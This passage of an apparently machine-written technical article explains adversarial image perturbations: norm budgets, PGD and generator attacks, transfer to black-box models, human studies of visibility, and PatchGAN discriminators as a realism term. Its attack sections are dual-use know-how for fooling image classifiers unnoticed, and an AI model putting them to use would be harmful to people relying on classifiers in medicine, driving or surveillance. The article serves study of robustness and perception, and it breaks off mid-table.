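# Patch discriminators and the visual naturalness of adversarial image perturbations

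## Adversarial perturbations, norm bounds and generative adversarial networks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that causes a machine-learning model to make an error. A person usually sees the same thing in the altered image as before, but an image classifier (a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list) gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep neural networks and named the altered images adversarial examples. Interest in the effect is partly practical, because classifiers are now used in medical diagnosis, driving and surveillance, where someone may have a reason to cause an error.

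Even small adversarial perturbations, within the norm bounds that attacks commonly use, can be visible as grain or speckle. One proposed remedy is to train the network that generates the perturbation against a patch discriminator, or PatchGAN, a second network that classifies small regions of the image as clean or altered.

### Adversarial examples

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, each between 0 and 255. If x is the clean image, the perturbation δ is a list of the same length that holds the change to each value, and the adversarial example is x + δ.

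An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives x + δ any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular label that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters when interpreting success rates. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an untargeted attack may only swap the two, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

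Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks, searching for the smallest δ that made the model assign a chosen label to a given image. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The effect of such a small change is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that if each of the n inputs moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change to the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. They argued that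 deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. When Wiyatno and colleagues reviewed the field, it was still an open question whether this was the whole explanation. The arithmetic does explain why these perturbations tend to cover the entire picture, since an attacker who may change every value a little has no reason to leave any unchanged.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

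A norm reduces δ to a single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 120, 64 and 200. The perturbation (+8, −8, +8) changes them to 128, 56 and 208. Its L∞ norm is 8 and its L2 norm is √192, about 13.9. The perturbation (0, 0, +12) changes only the third pixel, and both its norms are 12. The second perturbation is therefore smaller by L2 but larger by L∞, and an attacker limited to an L∞ norm of 8 can use only the first.

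That limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Papers usually give it in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8 means 8/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues capped the largest change because an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a change below that precision. Their best-known demonstration, against the classifier GoogLeNet, kept the change to about the size of the lowest-order bit. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) likewise changed the labels of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

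Budgets have since risen well above that level. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran their main comparison at 16/255 and noted that a larger ε typically improves attack success and reduces perceptual similarity. The argument from file precision no longer applies to a change of 16 pixel levels, so the budget is a convention about how much change is tolerable.

The researchers who established this convention acknowledged its limits. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and left the search for a better one to future work. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues chose the L∞ bound as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and called for more comprehensive notions of it. Neither norm depends on position, so shuffling the entries of δ around the image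 leaves both unchanged, although the result may look quite different.

### Two ways to make a perturbation

The first way is to optimise δ for one image at a time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, begins at the clean image or at a random point within the budget and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to every colour value. The loss is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the right label, and the gradient gives the direction in which each value would have to move to raise it.
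2. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values with a non-zero gradient move by the same amount.
3. Clip any value that has gone more than ε from its clean level back to the limit, and keep everything between 0 and 255.

With ε = 8 and α = 3, a pixel that starts at 200 and always has a positive gradient moves to 203, 206 and then 209, which clipping reduces to 208. A targeted attack instead moves pixels against the gradient to lower the loss for the chosen label. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same idea in a single step of size ε.

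Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, PGD gives a reasonable estimate of how much damage an attack can do within a given norm bound, at least when the perturbation does not have to look natural.

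The second way is to train a generator, a network that takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), the generator receives x and outputs a raw perturbation, which the program scales down if its norm exceeds the budget. The program then adds the perturbation to x, clips the result to the valid range and feeds it to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the generator's weights, where PGD would adjust the pixels, to reduce an attack loss that is lower when the classifier makes errors. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. Against Inception-v3, the generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image, whereas an optimisation attack may need minutes.

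Attack success rate is the share of perturbed images on which the target model makes the error the attacker wants. Poursaeed and colleagues report a similar measure, the fooling ratio, which counts every image whose predicted label changes, including those the model had already misclassified. With budgets of 7, 10 and 13 steps, their untargeted generator reached fooling ratios of 85.3%, 98.3% and 99.5% on Inception-v3, and 66.9%, 80.8% and 88.5% on the older VGG-16. Raising the budget from 7 steps to 10 added 13 to 14 points on both models. Raising it to 13 added nearly 8 more on VGG-16 but only about 1 on Inception-v3, where few images were left to fool.

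They also trained universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that work on most images, and the choice of norm visibly affected these patterns. Under an L2 limit of 2,000, or about five steps per value if spread evenly over 150,528 values, training concentrated part of the change in a bird-like shape in one corner. Under an L∞ limit, it spread the change out to use as much as the limit allowed at each pixel.

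### White-box access and transfer

Both PGD and the training of a generator need the gradient of the target model. An attacker who has the model's architecture and parameters has white-box access. Without this access, the attacker can craft images using a surrogate, another model whose parameters are available, and hope that the images also mislead the target. Adversarial examples that do so are said to transfer.

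Adversarial examples built on one model often fool another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), attackers trained substitutes for commercial classification systems after sending them only 800 queries. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the examples built on these substitutes, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. The universal perturbation that Poursaeed and colleagues trained on VGG-16 changed 89.6% of the labels assigned by VGG-19, a closely related network, and 52.2% of those assigned by ResNet-152, which has a different design. A perturbation trained on ResNet-152 changed 31.9% of VGG-16's labels.

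The surrogate's training also affects how well an attack works. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary surrogates with surrogates that had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on perturbed images. Attacks from ordinary surrogates left ordinary targets with an average accuracy of 32.88%, while attacks from adversarially trained surrogates left them with 26.58%. The gap was much wider for adversarially trained targets, at 48.09% and 13.16% respectively. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model supplied the gradients and which model the attacker tested the images on.

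### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained with opposing goals. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to produce new images that resemble a collection of real ones. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the real collection. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

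Both networks train on one quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, so this is called a min-max loss. A discriminator that outputs almost 1 on every real image and almost 0 on every generated one brings V close to its maximum of 0. If D cannot tell the two apart, its best output is ½ everywhere, which gives V = −log 4, about −1.39.

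For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of real and generated images at the input image. An image three times as likely among real images as among generated ones gets ¾. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against this discriminator, the generator can reduce V to −log 4 only by matching the distribution of real images exactly.

In practice, their program alternates between updating D and updating G, because fully training D before each update of G would take too much computation. Early in training, when generated images are easy to spot, the term log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives G little to learn from, so they suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If D assigns a generated image a probability of 0.01, the second form is 99 times as steep. The proof also does not carry over to real networks. *Mathematical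 Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold once G and D are neural networks.

To use a generative adversarial network for attacks, a researcher gives the generator photographs instead of random numbers and trains the discriminator to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones. The discriminator's output then provides a realism term, which penalizes perturbed images that look altered and is used alongside the attack loss.

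### Fidelity and naturalness

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a "naturally-looking input" that results from a small perturbation, and formalises this as a small distance between the perturbed image and the original. This common approach conflates fidelity, which is how close the perturbed image is to its clean original, with naturalness, which is how much it looks like an ordinary photograph to someone who has never seen the original. A photograph with slightly warmer colours can look natural despite being some distance from its original, while a faint grid across a clear sky can look wrong immediately even when that distance is very small. Wiyatno and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "imperceptible" examples and "inconspicuous" ones, which may be visible without arousing suspicion.

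The usual image-quality metrics divide along the same line. Three of them need the clean original and so measure fidelity:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared difference between two images on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. Higher is better.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images. Identical images score 1, and higher is better.
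- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained network and measures the distance between its internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements. Lower is better.

An L∞ budget sets a minimum PSNR. If no value changes by more than 8 steps, PSNR is at least about 30.1 decibels, and at 16 steps the minimum is about 24.0. When an attack uses its whole budget nearly everywhere, its PSNR is close to this minimum, so reporting it adds little information beyond the budget.

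Two further metrics come closer to measuring naturalness, and neither compares an image with its own original. NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) measures how far the local statistics of a single image are from those typical of undistorted photographs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a collection of perturbed images with a collection of real photographs, using the statistics of their features in an Inception network. Lower scores are better on both metrics, but FID cannot score an individual image.

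LPIPS and FID share a weakness in this setting because both rely on features from trained networks. In their 2014 paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected to using such features to measure perceptual distance, since a network can assign different classes to two images that look identical to a person.

Setting the perturbation δ to zero preserves the image perfectly but is useless to an attacker, because the model makes no new error. Naturalness is a looser requirement, since an image can differ from its original and still pass for a photograph. An attacker may therefore be able to make a perturbation look natural without losing its effect on the model, but an early trial was discouraging. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to the attack loss for their universal perturbations, found that it "led to sub-optimal results", and went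 on with the attack loss alone. Universal perturbations are a hard case, though, because the same pattern is added to every photograph and cannot be adapted to its content.

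## Why a perturbation inside the bound can still be visible

A norm bound limits the size of a perturbation but leaves its arrangement open, and human vision depends heavily on arrangement. The case against using a norm to measure visibility runs as follows:

1. The norm of δ stays the same if its entries trade places or change sign.
2. The visibility of δ can change a great deal when they do.
3. Two perturbations can therefore have the same norm even though one is obvious and the other is hard to see, so a norm cannot rank perturbations by visibility.

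The L2 and L∞ norms are p-norms. A p-norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm equals the largest absolute change. Both norms ignore the signs of the changes because they use absolute values, and they ignore where the changes occur in the image because neither a sum nor a maximum depends on order.

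The second premise is a claim about people. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) illustrates it with two altered versions of a photograph. The first adds a constant to every pixel, and the second adds the same constant with a random sign at each pixel. Both have a mean squared error of 400, which means each pixel changed by 20 levels. SSIM (structural similarity) is 0.982 for the first version and 0.403 for the second. Wang and Bovik helped develop SSIM, so the scores are not independent evidence, but the two pictures look very different.

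They also showed that visibility depends on the photograph underneath. When they added the same error image to two photographs, the damage looked much worse on one than on the other, although every p-norm of the error was the same. A larger error can also be less visible. Slight shifts, rotations and changes of scale gave a portrait of Einstein a mean squared error between 577 and 873 with a negligible loss of perceived quality, while a visibly noisy copy had an error of only 309.

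By this argument, a norm can't reliably rank perturbations by visibility, but a tight enough bound could still exclude every visible one. Attackers who use a norm bound usually assume that theirs is tight enough. Experiments with human viewers are needed to determine whether 8/255 or 16/255 is.

### Three perturbations with the same norm

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 8/255. One perturbation adds 8 levels to every colour value. A second forms a checkerboard, adding 8 to all three colours of one pixel and subtracting 8 from those of the pixels next to it. A third picks a sign at random for each of the 150,528 values. If no value reaches 0 or 255 and needs clipping, the figures are the same for all three:

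- L∞ = 8/255, or about 0.031
- L2 = 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2
- PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 decibels

The first image is slightly brighter than the original, and someone who had never seen the original would have no reason to suspect a change. The second has a fine mesh over it, in which neighbouring pixels have moved 16 levels apart. The third has coloured grain, because the red, green and blue values of each pixel move independently. An L∞ bound equally permits all 2^150,528 ways to choose the signs.

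The three patterns differ in spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern alternates between light and dark over a given distance. The brightening never alternates, so its frequency is zero. The checkerboard alternates at every pixel, giving 112 cycles across a row of 224 pixels, the most a row can hold. Random signs contain all frequencies in roughly equal amounts.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, measures this mixture by rewriting an image or perturbation as a sum of cosine waves. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) divided images into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, which gives 64 frequency bands, and used a model of human vision to estimate the smallest noticeable change in each band. These thresholds vary with frequency, whereas an L∞ bound is a single number. According to Deng and Karam, people are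 generally more sensitive to changes in regions where low frequencies dominate. They pushed the high-frequency part of a perturbation past its thresholds without making it much easier to see.

Viewing conditions also matter, because the eye's sensitivity to a pattern depends on how many cycles it has per degree of the visual field. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 42 pixels, so the checkerboard has about 21 cycles per degree along each row. Enlarging the image fourfold reduces this to about 5, close to the range where human vision is most sensitive to contrast. Grain that is faint at normal size can therefore become obvious when someone zooms in.

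### Where fine grain comes from

A perturbation inside the bound can be visible partly because sign-based attacks ignore the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient at four neighbouring pixel values is 0.9, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.7. With ε = 8, the fast gradient sign method produces the perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8. The two middle values hardly affect the model's loss, but they change as much as the outer two. PGD takes smaller steps and can reverse direction between them, but any value whose gradient keeps the same sign for long enough still reaches the limit. Penalising values that reach the limit is one possible remedy.

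*Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) attributes the visible damage to the bound, which lets every pixel change by up to the same amount regardless of its surroundings. Wang, Feng and colleagues examined the diverse inputs method (DIM), an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. At ε = 14, DIM altered pixels uniformly across the image, and the damage was most noticeable in smooth regions.

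The structure of the target model can also add a pattern to the perturbation. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. In many layers the kernel moves two pixels at a time, so its positions overlap at some pixels and not at others. This makes the gradient uneven too.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the kernel has weights (a, b, c) and moves two pixels at a time, and the gradient at every output of the layer is 1. Every second pixel lies under the right end of one kernel position and the left end of the next, so its gradient is a + c. The pixels in between lie only under the middle of the kernel, so their gradient is b. The kernel (1, −2, 1), which responds to fine detail, therefore produces the gradient +2, −2, +2, −2. A sign step with ε = 8 turns this into +8, −8, +8, −8, and the two-dimensional version of the kernel produces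 the checkerboard described above.

Real networks combine many kernels, and the gradient reaching them varies by position, so the pattern is seldom this regular. Max pooling, another way to reduce resolution, also makes gradients uneven. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so only that value receives a gradient.

A generator can produce the same kind of pattern without any sign step. Many generators shrink the image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarge it again, often with a transposed convolution, which performs the same arithmetic as the backward pass above. It turns a flat area of features into values that alternate between a + c and b, unless the two are equal. With three equal weights of 1, the output is 2, 1, 2, 1. Training can find weights that cancel the alternation, but an attack loss alone does not reward this, and the leftover grid becomes part of the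 perturbation. A generator can avoid the uneven overlap by copying neighbouring values to enlarge the features and then applying an ordinary convolution.

### How texture hides noise

The same noise can be obvious in one part of a picture and invisible in another. Wang and Bovik added noise of uniform strength to a photograph of a person. The noise looked severe on the face and in other smooth areas, but negligible in patterned and textured areas. This effect, called masking, is why grain is visible in a clear sky but hidden in gravel or foliage.

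Wang and colleagues estimated the effect with a model that engineers had developed for video compression. For each pixel, the smallest noticeable change is

T + L − 0.3 × min(T, L)

where T depends on the texture around the pixel and L on the local brightness. For brightness v above 127, L = 3(v − 127)/128 + 3. In a clear sky with a brightness of 200, T is zero and L is about 4.7, so a change of 8 levels should be visible. If the texture term were 12 at the same brightness, the threshold would rise to about 15.3, and the same 8 levels should pass unnoticed.

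They then replaced the uniform bound with a multiple of these thresholds and asked ten volunteers to rate the results. Each volunteer saw a perturbed image with its clean original for two seconds and scored it from 1 to 5, where 2 meant poor quality with disturbing artefacts and 3 meant acceptable distortion. Under the uniform bound of 14 levels, the fast gradient sign method scored 1.79. Under the varying bound it scored 2.88, with the same average success rate of 27.8% across six target models. DIM's score rose from 2.15 to 3.15, and its success rate from 49.5% to 50.3%.

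For DIM, the multiple was 2.35, which would limit the sky in the example to about 11 levels but allow about 36 in the textured area, more than twice the uniform limit. The images that people preferred could therefore have a larger L∞ norm than the ones they disliked. There were only ten raters, but an improvement of about a full point with no loss of attack strength is hard to reconcile with using the L∞ norm to measure visibility.

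In *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021) instead compared two noisy copies of one photograph with the same PSNR, 19.46 decibels. The copy with random, evenly spread noise looked clearly grainy, while the copy whose noise followed the picture's edges and textures looked much better. This PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 27 levels, well above the usual budgets, and the comparison rests on one pair of images that Quan and colleagues judged themselves.

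Their attacks, which queried the target model repeatedly without access to its gradients, showed a similar gap at lower noise levels. After 12,000 queries against the classifier ResNet-50, an attack that minimised the L2 norm reached a median PSNR of 29.31 decibels and a median SSIM of 0.66. The version that penalised changes to smooth areas most heavily had almost the same PSNR, 29.55, but an SSIM of 0.83.

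### Low-frequency perturbations

Sign steps, strided layers and transposed convolutions all tend to produce fine patterns, but *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) provides evidence against equating high frequency with visibility. The study ran an iterative sign-based attack on images of 299 by 299 pixels and used the DCT to remove selected frequencies from the perturbation. One version kept only the lowest 128 frequencies in each direction, which is 18.3% of all components. A stricter version kept the lowest 32, so its finest ripple was about 19 pixels long.

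Sharma and colleagues tested the perturbations on 1,000 images against the four best defences from a NeurIPS 2017 competition. Each defence processes the image before classification, for example by removing noise, smoothing it or resizing it at random. They placed these steps in front of an adversarially trained classifier and built the perturbations using the same classifier without the steps. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. Against the winning defence, a trained noise remover, they succeeded as often as they did without it.

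In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the low-frequency attack outperformed attacks limited to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, so its smaller search space alone does not explain the gain. It had no advantage against undefended models, where the unrestricted attack did better when it had the target's gradients. The gain therefore seems to come from a weakness in the defences, which protected much less against broad patterns than against fine ones.

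At 16/255, perturbations built from the lowest 128 frequencies or fewer were also visible. Sharma and colleagues described them as "indeed perceptible", although the main object in each picture was still easy to recognise. This fits Deng and Karam's point that the eye is generally more sensitive to changes at low frequencies. But low frequency does not guarantee visibility either. The uniform brightening has a frequency of zero and is the least suspicious of the three examples. Visibility also depends on the strength of the pattern and the picture behind it. A realism term that penalised only fine grain would still allow a generator to use broader patterns that people can see.

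Sharma and colleagues based these judgements on example images rather than a study of viewers. They also called the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at 16/255 and 32/255. That claim is doubtful, because in a later experiment most people could pick out perturbed faces at 16/255.

### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any p-norm matches human judgement. They first found that 27 of 32 papers on adversarial attacks used pixel p-norms, half of them because earlier papers had. They then recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. The participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used the arrow keys to adjust a perturbation's strength until the image looked just noticeably different from the original.

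Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. Two came from attacks on the classifier Inception v3, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other using PGD. The other eight changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering light ones. The sets ranged from a single value to all 268,203 in the image.

If people judged differences by a particular norm, every just noticeable perturbation of a photograph would have the same value of that norm. On the macaw photograph, the median L2 norm at which participants noticed PGD noise was about 1,049, measured in pixel levels. When the perturbation moved every value towards mid-grey, the median was about 4,402. These norms correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels per value. An L2 bound would limit both perturbations to the same norm, although people tolerated about four times as much of the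 shift towards grey.

That comparison counts against L2 alone, but Sen and colleagues also designed a test for all p-norms at once. A perturbation that changes s values by the same amount a has a p-norm of a × s^(1/p), so two such perturbations with equal s have equal norms only when a is also equal, whatever p is. On the cat image, changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered at random but at 37 levels when they lay around the eyes, a difference that no choice of p can account for.

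In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole image only at a median of 9.5. At those levels, the change to the square altered fewer values, each by less, so it was smaller by every p-norm yet just as noticeable. Sen and colleagues suspected that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

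They tried several alternatives to p-norms, and none matched the participants' judgements:

- Earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness values have to move to turn one image's distribution into the other's, was much larger for a just noticeable change to the whole image than for one to a small box.
- SSIM gave different scores to images of the panda that people found equally hard to tell from the original.
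- The distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 had a median of 13.6 for just noticeable PGD noise on the macaw, but 1.8 for scattered red dots.

The last result is unsurprising, because PGD is designed to change what the network computes. The same concern applies to LPIPS, which Sen and colleagues did not test. Another problem with replacing the norm with SSIM is that images developed visible unwanted textures when Quan and colleagues used SSIM as the only objective of an attack.

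In Sen and colleagues' study, the 3-norm varied less between just noticeable images than any other measure did, but it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs. Participants could return to the original at any time, so the study measured fidelity under conditions that make small differences easy to spot.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, ran a study closer to the question of naturalness. Their perturbations are meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from photographs. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side, one clean and one perturbed, and asked which was perturbed. The volunteers could also answer that the two were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three perturbation budgets, giving 780 judgements per budget.

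| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

Awad and colleagues used the highest budget for their main comparison, and it was also the limit in the NeurIPS competition. At that level, most viewers could find the perturbation when they had the clean image beside it. Some attacks in the same field have used a larger budget of 32/255.

The 35% score at 4/255 does not establish that a perturbation of that size is invisible. Xu and colleagues describe 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers. However, every pair contained a perturbed image, so "both the same" was always wrong. Someone who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, while someone who always guessed between the two images would average 50%. A score of 35% could come from pure guessing, or from viewers who spotted about a third of the perturbations and answered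 "the same" for the rest, and the published error rates do not distinguish between these possibilities. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed PGD noise at a typical change of only about 2 levels, although they could switch back and forth between versions of an image.

Xu and colleagues did not tell viewers which photograph was the original. To answer correctly without guessing, a viewer had to notice a difference and recognise which of the two faces looked altered. The high score at 16/255 is therefore evidence that the perturbation reduced naturalness as well as fidelity, though the altered face would have been harder to identify if shown alone.

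## What a patch discriminator measures

A change of 8 pixel levels can disappear in gravel but stand out in a clear sky, so a realism term has to account for the image around each change. A patch discriminator does this by learning what small regions of clean photographs look like. It outputs a grid of probabilities, one for each of many overlapping regions, whereas a whole-image discriminator outputs a single probability per image.

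Li and Wand (2016), in *Precomputed Real-Time Texture Synthesis with Markovian Generative Adversarial Networks*, used an early patch discriminator to synthesise textures such as ivy. They ran images through the classifier VGG-19 and trained the discriminator to score small patches of the classifier's internal features, with a target of 1 for patches from the example texture and −1 for patches from the synthesised image. Later in 2016, Isola and colleagues applied the idea directly to pixels and named the result PatchGAN. It was part of pix2pix, a system for image-to-image translation, which turns one kind of picture into another, such as a map of labels into a photograph.

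### The five layers

The copy of the pix2pix code on Hugging Face builds the default discriminator from five convolutions. Each convolution adds a one-position border of zeros to its input, then slides 4-by-4 kernels across the result. The stride is the number of positions a kernel moves at each step.

| Layer | Stride | Output grid for a 256×256 image | Values per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128×128 | 64 |
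| 2 | 2 | 64×64 | 128 |
| 3 | 2 | 32×32 | 256 |
| 4 | 1 | 31×31 | 512 |
| 5 | 1 | 30×30 | 1 |

After each of the first four convolutions, the network multiplies negative values by 0.2 and leaves positive values unchanged. The middle three layers also rescale their values to a standard range. The fifth layer outputs one number per position, and a sigmoid function converts that number into a probability, which is the score for one region of the image.

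*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces an output. AI Summer gives a formula for working it out from the last layer back to the first. If r neighbouring outputs of a layer depend on a strip of its input, the first output needs k positions, where k is the kernel width, and each further output adds s more, where s is the stride. The strip is therefore s × r + (k − s) positions wide. For a single verdict, r starts at 1:

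1. Layer 5 has stride 1, so the verdict depends on 1 × 1 + 3 = 4 positions in each direction.
2. Layer 4 also has stride 1, and those 4 positions depend on 4 + 3 = 7.
3. Layer 3 has stride 2, which gives 2 × 7 + 2 = 16.
4. Layer 2 gives 2 × 16 + 2 = 34.
5. Layer 1 gives 2 × 34 + 2 = 70 pixels of the image.

Each output value depends on a region of 70 by 70 pixels. The discriminator's three strides of 2 multiply to a total stride of 8, so neighbouring regions start 8 pixels apart and share most of their area. Affine Layer's *Image-to-Image Translation in Tensorflow* describes the output as a 30×30 image in which each pixel represents how believable one such region is.

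A pixel well inside the image belongs to 64 to 81 regions. A corner pixel belongs to only 9, because the outermost regions extend 23 pixels beyond the edge into the border of zeros. Pixels also differ in influence within a region. The central pixel can affect the output along 784 routes through the grid positions of the five layers, while a corner pixel of the region has only one. The middle of a region therefore usually affects the output much more than its edge does, so the area that matters is smaller than 70 by 70 pixels.

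The network applies the same weights, about 2.8 million of them, at every position, so it can process images of other sizes. A 224×224 image gives a 26×26 grid. A 32×32 image, a common size in small test collections, gives a 2×2 grid in which each of the four regions covers the whole image, so the network is effectively a whole-image discriminator. To compare small regions at that size, it would need fewer layers.

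### How averaging treats a local flaw

Training works as it does with a whole-image discriminator, except that the loss is averaged over the grid of patch outputs. The generator's realism term is the average of −log D, where D is the discriminator's output for one patch.

Suppose the discriminator cannot tell whether an image is clean, and all 900 verdicts are 0.5. The average loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose a small flaw lowers ten of the verdicts to 0.01. Each of the ten contributes 4.605 instead, and the average becomes

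(890 × 0.693 + 10 × 4.605) / 900 ≈ 0.737

The loss has risen by only about 6%, although the discriminator classifies ten regions as altered with near certainty. A whole-image discriminator that detected the same flaw with the same confidence would give a loss of 4.605. The average depends mainly on how much of the image looks altered, so a single bad spot has little effect.

Ten is a low count for a flaw in the middle of an image, where each pixel falls within at least 64 regions. It is more plausible for a flaw near a corner, or for one that the discriminator detects only near the centre of a region. If 81 verdicts fell to 0.01, the loss would be about 1.05.

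The gradient is more responsive than the loss. For −log D, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input has magnitude 1 − D. That is 0.99 for a region with a score of 0.01 and 0.5 for one with a score of 0.5, so each exposed region gets about twice the gradient of an unexposed one. Li and Wand point out that each patch receives its own gradient, so the correction goes where the flaw is. The ten exposed regions still supply only about 2% of the total, because the 890 others also contribute to the gradient for the generator's weights.

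The original min-max term, log(1 − D), would reverse this. An exposed region would get one-fiftieth of the gradient of an unexposed one, so training would do little to correct the regions that need it.

The order of averaging also matters, though less. Isola and colleagues describe averaging the discriminator's responses, whereas the code on Hugging Face computes a loss for each response and averages the losses. In the example, averaging the probabilities first would give a loss of 0.704 instead of 0.737, which penalizes the flaw even less.

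Averaging the loss over regions suits the perturbations that attacks usually produce. Grain across the whole picture can be detectable in hundreds of regions at once, which raises the loss steeply. Averaging works less well against a perturbation concentrated in one place, because the average rises only slightly. A generator could therefore learn to leave a visible blemish there if the blemish improves the attack term of its loss by more than it raises the average.

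### The Markov assumption

Two pixels more than 69 apart horizontally or vertically never fall within the same patch, so none of the discriminator's outputs depends on both. Isola and colleagues say this models the image as a Markov random field, assuming that pixels more than a patch diameter apart are independent. In a Markov random field, once a pixel's neighbourhood is known, the rest of the image does not help predict it.

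Treating distant pixels as independent works well for textures, because someone continuing a patch of gravel needs to look only at the gravel nearby. Models of texture commonly make the same assumption, which is why Isola and colleagues called the PatchGAN a form of texture loss. The assumption works poorly for a face or a street. If someone cut a large photograph into quarters and swapped them, the discriminator's scores would change mainly in regions that cross the new seams or touch the edges of the image, because the texture elsewhere would be the same.

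Li and Wand found the strengths and weaknesses we would expect from this assumption. Methods based on local patches reproduced fine detail well but needed extra guidance to get the overall structure right. Larger patches preserved more of the texture's structure but made the model less flexible. When Li and Wand instead trained a generator to minimise the pixel-by-pixel distance to a target image, its output was too smooth.

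Their generator enlarged its features with transposed convolutions, which can leave a regular grid in the output. Such patterns remained visible in areas without texture even after training against the patch discriminator, so scoring patches separately does not automatically remove the grid. However, that discriminator worked on VGG-19 features and may have missed patterns that one working on pixels would detect.

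### How large the regions should be

Isola and colleagues compared four region sizes on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which every pixel has a label such as "road" or "car". The generator produced a photograph from the labels. A separate network then labelled the generated photograph, and the score was the share of pixels whose new labels matched the originals.

| Region size | Per-pixel accuracy |
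|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.39 |
| 16×16 | 0.65 |
| 70×70 | 0.66 |
| 286×286 | 0.42 |

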